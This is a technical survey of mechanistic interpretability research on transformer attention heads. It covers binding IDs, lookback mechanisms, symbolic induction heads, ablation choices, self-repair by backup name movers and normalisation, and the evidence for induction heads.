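Merullo and colleagues found that, on ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. At a comma, for instance, they attend to earlier items. To study this, the researchers wrote prompts that list several objects and then repeat all but one in a different order, so the model has to supply the missing object.

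With more than two objects, varying the signal of one head could move L9H9's attention only to the first or last object. Varying three signals together could move it to any object, though this started to fail at around nine or ten objects. When the researchers set the signals according to the position of the right answer, accuracy on lists of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. Because the researchers supplied the position, the result shows that L9H9 can use such a signal, but not that the model can find the right position unaided.

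In GPT-2 Medium, inhibition heads do not consistently attend to the right colours in a task about coloured objects. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) speculates that this happens because information about which object the question concerns is not yet available when these heads run.

The list results seem to conflict with the finding that the position signal depends on "and". In a list such as "a plate, a pear, a pen, and a textbook", the plate and the pear both come before "and", so the side they are on can't distinguish them. But Kissane and colleagues altered what layers 5 and 6 supply, while Merullo and colleagues altered what the S-inhibition heads write in layers 7 and 8. GPT-2 Small may use "and" as one clue to an item's place in a list, and the S-inhibition heads may then pass on that place. Changing "and" to "alongside" and measuring how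 far the S-inhibition heads' output moves along the directions that Merullo and colleagues identified could test this.

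## Heads that pass on which items belong together

After "The apple is in box A, the pear is in box B", a language model can answer the question "Which box is the apple in?" The model has to record in its residual stream that "apple" goes with "A", because the same sentence works with any objects and any boxes, so the answer can't be in its weights. Researchers call this problem binding.

One solution is to add the same tag to both members of a pair. Suppose the vector at "apple" is the sum of a part for the word and a part for tag 1, and the vector at "A" is the sum of a part for the letter and a part for tag 1. "Pear" and "B" carry tag 2. Two heads can then answer the question:

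1. At the end of the question, a head attends to "apple" in the first sentence. Its OV circuit keeps the tag and discards the word, so it writes tag 1.
2. A later head reads tag 1 into its query, attends to the box whose key contains tag 1, and copies the letter "A".

The first head has almost no direct effect on the logits, although its attention pattern suggests that it fetches the word "apple". The second head can't find the right box without the first. Tags are more general than the position signal in IOI, which only has to distinguish two names.

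### Multiple-choice letters in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found a similar division of labour in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it exam questions with four options labelled A to D, and it had to output the letter of the right one.

The "correct letter" heads attend from the last position to the correct letter and raise its logit. One of them, L40H62, has the largest direct effect of any component. The attention pattern describes what these heads do well, but it doesn't show how they find the correct letter. Each letter comes before the text of its option, so the vector at "C" can't contain any information about that text.

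L24H18 is important to how the model chooses its answer. It attends from the last position to the text of the right option, and its total effect is far larger than its direct effect because its output feeds the queries of the correct letter heads. These later heads need information from L24H18 about which option the text belongs to, although its attention pattern suggests that it fetches the content of the answer.

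To find out what the correct letter heads' queries represent, Lieberum and colleagues reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, without losing performance on normal questions. They suspected that these dimensions encoded "Nth item in a list". When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the signal is partly a place in a list and partly specific to the usual letters. The researchers also transferred the signal between prompts of different lengths, so it is not mainly a token position.

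### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, isolated the tag itself, which they call a binding ID. They used a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. In their main task, they gave the model a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in.

They first replaced the stored vectors for one country with those for a country from another text, keeping everything else fixed. The model then paired the new country with the same person. Next they altered the position encodings so that the vectors for the two people, or the two countries, swapped positions. The answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't pairing people and countries by token position.

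Feng and Steinhardt then proposed that a country *a* in pair *k* has the representation

$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k)$$

where *f*(*a*) depends on the country and *b*(*k*) is the tag. Averaging over many texts removes the differences between countries. Subtracting the average for the first pair from the average for the second leaves *b*(1) − *b*(0), if pairs count from zero. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their tags without changing the countries. The same method works for people.

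| Tags exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most informative because the second exchange restores the right pairing. If the intervention merely damaged the model, applying it twice would do more damage. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

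The tags also transfer between tasks. With three pairs, the researchers removed the tags from the capitals task, which brought accuracy close to the chance level of 0.33, and added tags from other tasks:

| Source of the tags | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.88 |
| All people listed before all countries | 0.87 |
| Fruits | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| Biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

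Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in all the sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia models they tested, but not in every task. On one question-answering task, they found a different mechanism, which they call direct binding. They didn't identify the heads involved, and only speculated that some heads compare binding IDs when computing attention scores.

### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) describes how a model could use such tags to retrieve information. In a "lookback", the model makes two copies of a reference. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is information that may be needed later. The other copy, the pointer, reaches a later token. The QK circuit matches the pointer to the address, and the OV circuit copies the payload to the later token.

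They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question asks what one of them believes a container holds. In their account, each character, object and drink gets an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its type. The model then answers in two lookbacks:

- The binding lookback matches the character and object in the question to the right drink, and brings back that drink's ordering ID.
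- The answer lookback uses this ordering ID to find the same drink again, and brings back the word.

The last token attends to the same drink in both steps, so two heads could have identical attention patterns on this story even though one passes on "second drink" and the other passes on "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching the residual stream at the last token. The original story's answer was "coffee", the second drink. The donor story had the pairs in the opposite order and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as expected if the vector already contained the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story.

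The patched vector supplied a reference to the first drink, which later layers looked up in the original story. It can't have supplied "beer" itself, because "beer" did not occur in the donor and was the answer to neither story. The researchers ran each experiment on 80 pairs of stories.

A further experiment shows how patching can miss a lookback. When the story states whether one character can see the other, the model has to use that sentence later. The researchers patched the sentence and the later question tokens from a story in which the visibility was different:

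| Tokens patched | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | after 31 |
| Both | 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone. Prakash and colleagues argue that each patch changed only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer matched. For the same reason, patching a single head may have no effect even if the head carries part of a reference the model uses.

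These experiments patched whole residual stream vectors, or selected parts of them, rather than the outputs of single heads. They show what information is present at each layer, but not which heads put it there.

### Swapping the word and swapping the role

The method that separated names from positions in the S-inhibition heads can also show whether a head passes on a word or its role. The experimenter writes two altered versions of the text, one changing only the word's role and the other only the word itself. Patching the head's output from each version into a run on the original text shows whether the answer follows the change in role or the change in word.

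In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the heads of Llama-3-70B. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and an incomplete third example. Under the rule ABA, the third item repeats the first, and under ABB, it repeats the second. The researchers filled the slots with random English tokens so that the model could not rely on word associations, and it still got 95% right.

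Take the prompt "cat dog cat, sun map sun, pen cup", which should continue with "pen". The two altered texts make opposite predictions:

| Text that supplies the head's output | Its own answer | Answer if the head passes on the role | Answer if the head passes on the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role changed: "dog cat cat, map sun sun, cup pen" | pen | cup | pen |
| Word changed: "cat dog cat, sun map sun, cup pen" | cup | pen | cup |

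In the first row, the altered text has the same answer as the original, so a head that copies the answer would change nothing. A head that passes on the rule "repeat the second item" would make the model choose "cup". In the second row, the rule stays the same, so only the word can make a difference.

#### Three types of head

Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far the patch moved the logits towards the changed answer. If Δ is the logit of "cup" minus the logit of "pen", the causal mediation score is

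$$s = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{original}}$$

averaged over 20 prompts that the model answered correctly and over both rules. Relatively few heads had high scores, and they fell into three groups:

| Type of head | Where it acts | Change it follows | Where it attends | What it appears to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction head | Early layers, third item of each complete example | Role | The earlier item that the third one repeats | Which slot that item was in |
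| Symbolic induction head | Middle layers, last position | Role | The third items of the complete examples | The role of the next item |
| Retrieval head | Late layers, last position | Word | The item that should come next | The word |

The attention pattern describes only the retrieval heads well. At the second "cat", a symbol abstraction head attends to the first "cat", so it looks like a head that copies "cat" or merely detects a repeated word. A symbolic induction head attends to "cat" and "sun" from the end of the prompt, but copying either word would promote a wrong answer.

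The published plots show negative scores as zero. A head that pushed against the expected change would therefore look like one with no effect, so these plots can't be used to find suppressing heads.

#### Whether the outputs follow the role

The scores measure how a head's output affects the answer. Yang and colleagues also compared the outputs directly. For each of 40 sets of tokens, they wrote four prompts in which the same words took different roles, then measured how similar a head's outputs were across all the prompts. Outputs that represent roles should be similar whenever the role is the same, even if every word is different, while outputs that represent words should be similar only across prompts with the same word.

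The outputs of the ten highest-scoring symbol abstraction heads and the ten highest-scoring symbolic induction heads depended mostly on the role, while those of the retrieval heads depended on the word. But outputs in the first two groups were also somewhat more similar when the word was the same, so the "symbols" are not entirely abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models often reason better about some subjects than others.

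Other evidence also suggests that a model's abstract representations may not determine its behaviour. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people with 46 language models on everyday questions, such as what happens to soup when someone turns on the stove. They found some neurons that responded to a question's abstract structure and others that responded to its specific content. The content-sensitive neurons were mainly responsible for the similarity between the models' answers and people's. The study examined neurons rather than heads, and similarity to human answers rather than accuracy, so it doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues. The result is still a reason to test whether a role signal affects a model's behaviour before concluding that the model relies on it.

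#### Ablations and comparisons with known heads

Yang and colleagues tested whether the model needs these heads by ablating them in order of their scores, one type at a time. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. As a control, they ablated the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, and they had to remove nearly all heads before the damage was comparable.

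This is strong evidence that the task depends on the high-scoring heads. The contrast would probably be smaller with randomly chosen controls, since the lowest-scoring heads are the least likely to matter. The ablations also can't confirm what the heads pass on, because removing a head that carries a role can do the same damage as removing one that carries a word.

Symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly a head shows the induction pattern. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a measure that identifies heads that produce function vectors, outputs that summarise the task shown in a prompt's examples.

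The second correlation points to an ambiguity. In this task, the rule determines the next item's role, so the swap test would give the same results whether a head passes on "the rule is ABB" or "the next item has role B". A longer rule such as ABBA could distinguish them, because the rule stays the same while the next role changes from B at the third item to A at the fourth. If patching a head's output from one point to the other changed the answer, the head would be passing on more than the rule.

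### What the tag encodes

Feng and Steinhardt describe the tag as an abstract label, while Prakash and colleagues describe it as a place in an order. But averaging over texts could produce a usable tag only if the first pair gets nearly the same tag in every text, so Feng and Steinhardt's labels also follow the order in which the pairs appear. Their position experiment shows that the model doesn't recompute this order from the tokens' locations when it answers.

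In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested order against two alternatives. The model could look for the word mentioned in the question (the lexical mechanism) or hold a pointer to the answer itself (the reflexive mechanism).

In one example, the original text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The donor text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers patched the stream at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer:

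| What the patched vector refers to | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The second pair | jam |
| The pair that contains "Ann" | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

The test covered nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using texts with up to 20 groups of items. When the patched vector referred to the first or last group, order almost entirely determined the answer. For groups in the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers were items from groups near the one that order predicted, so the order signal was still present but imprecise.

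This also explains why order predicted the model's answers so well in Prakash and colleagues' stories, which have two characters, so every item is either first or last. Their result is evidence against the lexical mechanism in that setting, because a search for Carla and her cup would have returned "coffee" instead of "beer". Their experiment couldn't have detected a reflexive pointer, because the donor's answer, "tea", did not occur in the original story.

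#### Why a model would need a pointer to the answer

Which alternative took over in the middle depended on the answer's position in its group. When the answer came last, as in "What does Tim love?", the lexical mechanism dominated. The vector at "tea" can include information about "Tim", so a search for "Tim" can find "tea".

The question "Who loves tea?" is harder, because the vector at "Tim" can't include information about "tea", which comes later. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea". It then copies this pointer to "tea" in the question, and from there to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find "Tim". A head that attends from the second "tea" to the first may therefore be copying a pointer to a different word.

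To check this route, the researchers blocked attention in Gemma 2 2B on texts about objects in boxes. When the answer was the first item of its pair, they stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier copy and the token after that copy in layers 8 to 12, which cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer was the second item, they stopped the queried word from attending to any of the paired items in all layers, and accuracy was still 90%.

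#### How well the mixture predicts the model

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the candidate in group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i \mid i_P,\sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the order, lexical and reflexive signals refer to. The first term is a bell curve whose width σ depends on $i_P$. The other two terms each add weight to a single group, and those weights also vary with the group.

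The researchers fitted the mixture formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers and compared its predictions with the model's, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical distributions. The formula scored 0.95 on average. An alternative that put all its probability on the group predicted by order scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 overstates how much the two extra mechanisms contribute. A prediction that allows only one answer scores low whenever the model spreads its probability over several, even if that probability is centred on the right group. Order alone, modelled as a bell curve, scored 0.69, 0.84 and 0.74 when the answer was the first, middle and last item of its group, respectively. Adding the lexical and reflexive signals still improves the prediction considerably, but much of the gap comes from modelling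 order as a bell curve instead of a single answer.

#### Separating a word from a pointer to it

In the four-pair example, the model could have answered "pie" because the patched vector held a pointer to "pie" or because it already held the word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested these explanations by changing the donor's answer to a word that did not occur in the original text, such as "cod". A vector that contains the word should make the model answer "cod", but with only a pointer, the model would have no "cod" in the text to retrieve.

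At the last layer before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod". One layer later it did, so the model can give an answer that is missing from the text. The vector at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer.

The word-and-role test may not distinguish a head that passes on a word from one that passes on a pointer to it, because a pointer to "cup" also changes when the word changes. In Yang and colleagues' word swap, both "pen" and "cup" occur in the original prompt, so some of their retrieval heads could be supplying pointers that later heads use. Repeating the patch with a word that is missing from the original prompt would distinguish the two kinds of head, and so would measuring each head's direct effect on the word's logit.

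## Removing a head to measure its effect, and how other heads compensate

GPT-2 Small completes IOI sentences almost as well after all three of its name movers are removed, even though these heads attend to the right name, copy it and have a large direct effect on the logits. Interpreting a result like this requires knowing how the experimenter removed the heads and how the rest of the model changed afterwards.

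### Choices in an ablation

To remove a head, an experimenter must replace its output with something else. Replacing it with zero also removes any constant that later layers rely on, while an average may be a vector that the head never writes on a real text. Resample ablation instead inserts the head's output on another text. That output is realistic but contains information from the other text, so the experimenter should test several replacements. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of whole attention layers with outputs from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied considerably between replacements.

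Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes information about which name the head writes but preserves the information that it writes a name. They computed a separate average for each sentence template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. A single average over all templates would also have removed grammatical information, so some of the measured effect could have had nothing to do with choosing between the names.

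The experimenter must also decide which parts of the model may respond to the removal:

| What the experimenter recomputes | What the ablation measures | Can later heads compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final logits | Direct effect | No |
| Everything except attention patterns | Effects through the content that later heads and MLPs read | Only without changing where they attend |
| Everything | Total effect | Yes |

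The middle row is the pattern-preserving ablation of Olsson and colleagues. They ran the model once to save all attention patterns, then ran it again without the head under study, forcing the other heads to use their saved patterns. This prevents later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere, but it also hides any effect the removed head has through those heads' attention patterns. The S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so removing them with all patterns fixed should have little effect on the answer, even though the model depends on them.

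Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used a similar design to study why language models often start getting worse at predicting human reading times early in training. They set one head's attention weights to zero at a time and kept the original attention of all the others. The results differed between models and texts, and they concluded that specific heads do not explain the decline. But because the other heads' attention was fixed, the experiment could not detect a head that worsens the predictions by changing where later heads attend.

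Removing one head at a time can miss heads that do the same work. Kadem and Zheng point out that a common way of testing explanations assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. Interchangeable heads break this assumption. Testing every group of heads is rarely possible, since even the 26 heads in the IOI circuit form about 67 million groups. Wang and colleagues instead built up groups one head at a time, looking for removals that affected their circuit and the full model differently. For some groups, the circuit's and the full model's logit differences ended up as much as 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. These groups mixed heads of several types, so grouping heads by their known function would not have found them.

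### Backup name movers in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers together to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%. With those heads still removed, they repeated path patching to measure the direct effect of every remaining head. Several heads that had contributed little now contributed most to the right answer. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, L10H7, even raised it.

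They selected eight of the newly important heads and called them backup name movers, using an effect of 2% as an arbitrary threshold. In the intact model, these heads do not all behave alike:

- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 resemble name movers.
- L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both.
- L11H2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it.
- L9H7 attends to the second "John".

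Attention patterns from the intact model would therefore not have identified these heads as a group of substitutes.

Once the name movers are removed, the answer depends largely on the backup heads. Researchers tested this in a reduced model, where every head outside the proposed circuit had its average output. The logit difference was 2.62 with the full circuit, 2.11 without the three name movers, and 0.81 without the name movers and six of the backup heads. Removing only the four S-inhibition heads lowered it to 0.24, so the other heads in the circuit did not make up for their loss.

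#### Less suppression and more copying

McDougall and colleagues found two ways in which later heads restore the logit difference. Both depend on the name movers' output, which reaches the queries of later heads:

| Type of head | When the name movers have promoted "Mary" | When the name movers are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends more to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends less to "Mary" and lowers its logit less |
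| Backup head | Attends less to "Mary" | Attends more to "Mary" and raises its logit |

To measure each head's share, they compared its direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The share of head *c* is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the later heads. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. It is unclear exactly which ablation this figure describes, because the text says that the researchers removed all three name movers while the caption of the plot mentions only those in layer 9.

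Weaker suppression of "Mary" can raise L10H7's contribution to zero, but not above it. A positive contribution probably means that the head now lowers the "John" logit more than the "Mary" logit. This would fit the finding that, without the name movers' signal, L10H7 attends almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John".

When McDougall and colleagues intervened on the changes that reach the later heads' queries, removing the component along the correct name's unembedding vector had little effect on most backup heads. Some other part of the name movers' output seems to keep them from copying the name.

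Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest that earlier components write a signal that a name needs copying, and that the first head to copy the name also cancels this signal. If that head were removed, the signal would remain and a later head would respond to it. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names, which supports this explanation. They also found heads that respond to their own output in this way. For example, the direct effect of L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium fell when they added three times the head's output to its input.

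#### How L11H10 offsets the loss of L10H7

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. L10H7 normally lowers the logit of "Mary" before L11H10 reads the residual stream. If L10H7 is removed, the stream predicts "Mary" more strongly, so L11H10 attends to "Mary" more and suppresses it more.

This fits the IOI results, in which removing both heads from the reduced model raised the logit difference by more than the two separate removals combined. Wang and colleagues report two starting logit differences for the reduced model, 3.1 and 2.62, and the result holds with either.

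McDougall and colleagues found the same interaction on web text. They removed L10H7's output from the input of all later components but kept its direct contribution to the logits. L11H10 then suppressed tokens that L10H7 had already suppressed, and the loss rose. When they left L10H7's output in L11H10's input, the loss rose only about half as much.

### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which trains a model to tolerate the loss of its parts. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

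"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes an experiment with 1,209 factual prompts that the model could complete correctly, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The experiment replaced the output of one attention layer at a time and measured the logit of the model's preferred token. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that directly contributed 1 logit would therefore lower the token's logit by only about 0.3. For earlier layers, much of the compensation came from later attention layers. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from MLPs that lowered the preferred token's logit less than they had before the replacement.

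McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a total effect can be zero. Suppose a component contributes *x* to a logit and a later component adds a response *f*, so that the result is $x + f$:

- With erasure, *f* is always −*x*. The result is 0 whether or not the first component is working.
- With self-repair in the strict sense, *f* is 0 while the first component works and replaces the missing contribution when it fails. The result is the same in both cases.

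Removing the first component leaves the final result unchanged under both erasure and strict self-repair. Its contribution never affected the result under erasure, but it was the source of the answer under strict self-repair until it was removed. In the IOI circuit, the negative heads perform partial erasure and the backup heads perform partial repair.

#### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

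$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers tested each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models up to the size of Llama-7B. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the average is a poor guide to any single token. For some tokens, the model did better without the head. L20H14 in Pythia-410M often had a substantial direct effect, but this effect did not predict the result of removing the head.

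#### The part played by normalisation

Some self-repair comes from the final normalization rather than from a response by other heads or MLPs. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final residual stream vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, which scales up every remaining contribution to the logits.

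For a head whose output reaches nothing except the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where "logit" is the right token's original logit, measured from the average over the vocabulary. Suppose this logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

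How often the LayerNorm divisor shrinks after a head is removed depends on what replaces the head's output. Among the 2% of tokens on which L11H2 in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the divisor shrank on 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been adding to it.

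Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which removes negative values and probably raises the average. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, and either holding the normalisation factor at its original value or using path patching.

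#### Neurons that erase less

A few neurons in later MLPs also contribute to self-repair. In the intact model, these neurons lower the logit that the head raises. If the head adds 1 to the logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that in over 40% of cases a single neuron in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of L30H8's direct effect.

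The neurons involved in this kind of compensation change from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An experimenter therefore can't prevent the compensation by disabling a fixed set of neurons.

#### Corrections between layers

More recent work suggests that erasure is normal in many models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the output of the layer before it. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and the effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

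They then scaled one layer's output to between zero and twice its normal size before passing it to the next layer. The reversal grew almost in proportion to the output. When they removed the output, the next layer often added something in the direction of the removed output, especially early in the model. The researchers caution that this response may have a different cause from the reversal, because no layer is missing when a model runs normally.

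Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers, so their result doesn't show how much of a single head's output the next layer reverses. It is still a reason to interpret direct effects in these models carefully, because the next layer may remove part of what a head writes before it reaches the logits. GPT-2 did not show this reversal, so reversal can't explain its backup name movers.

### Heads that do different work on different text

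A head can be important to a model and still have no effect on the texts in an experiment. For example, L16H25 in Llama 2-7B matters for code but hardly at all for Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 Small also has heads with more than one documented behaviour.

L5H5 and L6H9 are the clearest case of heads with two roles, though both roles may use the same mechanism. They help supply the position signal on IOI sentences, and Wang and colleagues found that they are also among the 20 heads that contribute most to the next token's logit on repeated sequences of random tokens. An experimenter who measured only direct effects on IOI sentences, or who tested only on random tokens, would miss their role in the position signal.

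A standard test can miss a head, as happened with L0H10. In IOI sentences, this head attends from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues classified it as a duplicate-token head with a diffuse pattern. But it did not stand out on their test for such heads, which uses random tokens. On web text, they found that L0H10 usually attends to the current token but switches to an earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name. Random tokens contain few names, so the test almost never included a repeated one.

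Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in general text even when the regular name movers are intact. The term "backup" describes only how they behave on IOI sentences, where other heads have already copied the name.

### Interpreting a near-zero effect

An average effect near zero can hide large effects that cancel. McDougall and colleagues found that the direct effects of L8H10 and L9H5 worsen most of GPT-2 Small's predictions on web text, even though both heads are useful on average. The average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, is therefore worth checking before other explanations.

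If the total effect is small on nearly every text in the sample, there are four main possibilities:

- **Idle:** the head writes nothing that the model uses.
- **Redundant:** another head already does the same work, and one of them is enough for the measure in use, such as accuracy.
- **Compensated:** later components, or the normalisation, change when the head is missing.
- **Wrong inputs:** the head has a function, but the texts don't call for it.

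A different experiment separates each pair:

| Possibilities | Experiment | Result that decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| Idle or redundant | Remove the head together with heads that write similar vectors | Extra damage beyond removing the others alone means the head is redundant |
| Idle or compensated | Hold later components and the normalisation at their original values, then remove the head | A clear effect means that something normally compensates |
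| Idle or wrong inputs | Search varied texts for positions where the head's output is unusual, and remove it there | An effect at those positions means the first texts were the wrong ones |
| Redundant or compensated | Record the outputs of the other components before and after removal | Changes that offset the loss mean compensation; redundant heads continue as before |
| Redundant or wrong inputs | Remove the whole group on the original texts | Extra damage means redundancy |
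| Compensated or wrong inputs | Measure the head's direct effect on the original texts | A clear direct effect means compensation |

The two experiments that rely on direct effects need an adjustment for heads that act through later heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. For these, the experimenter should measure the change in the later heads' queries, keys or values instead of the change in the logits.

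None of these experiments can prove that a head is idle on all text, because it may have a function only on text the experimenter hasn't tried. Anyone who claims that a head is idle should therefore specify which texts the claim covers.

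## Heads with an induction pattern and little effect when removed

An induction head attends from a repeated token A to the token B that followed A earlier, and raises the logit of B. Researchers who removed heads with this attention pattern have reported effects ranging from almost none to a drop in accuracy to near chance.

### Choosing heads by their pattern

The usual test for the induction pattern needs no natural text. A researcher generates *s* random tokens, repeats the sequence, and averages the attention that each repeated token gives to the token after its earlier copy:

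$$\text{pattern score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

In a sequence of the form A B … A, a head has an induction score of 1 if it always puts all its attention from the second A on B. The score depends only on attention weights, so a head that suppresses B can score as highly as one that copies it.

Many studies still use this score alone. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argue that it is sufficient because earlier work found high copying ability mostly in less relevant heads. They acknowledge that it is only a proxy, and that confirming a true induction head requires studying its mechanism. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, also select heads by pattern, reasoning that nearly all heads have some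 copying ability.

This is a reasonable argument that a copying score would not help find induction heads, but it doesn't show that the heads with the pattern copy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, checked whether they do in a 1-billion-parameter language model. They took the ten heads with the highest pattern scores and replaced each one's output at the last position with its average over ordinary text. For two of the ten, the probability of the right token rose, so these heads had been suppressing it.

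The number of heads with an induction pattern is also a poor measure of how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a dedicated copying component and counts any head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head. At a sequence length of 128, these models had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15. The models with the copying component still copied better, because that component did most of the copying.

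### Removals that do large damage

Crosbie and Shutova removed heads from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They selected the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest pattern scores (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B) and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Their main tasks required the model to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. In one, "X H X H" had the label "Foo" because it repeats a pair of letters, and a random sequence such as "Z E W F" had the label "Bar". In another, the label for a pair of words depended on the words' categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels had no useful meaning of their own, so the model had to learn them from the prompt.

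Crosbie and Shutova also tested whether the heads need their attention pattern. They left the heads in place but prevented each token from attending to tokens that had followed a similar token earlier. At the colon before the answer, for instance, a head could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. To do this, they set the blocked attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights zero. The table gives accuracy in percent for the top 1% of heads:

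| Model and task | Intact | Heads removed | Pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 |
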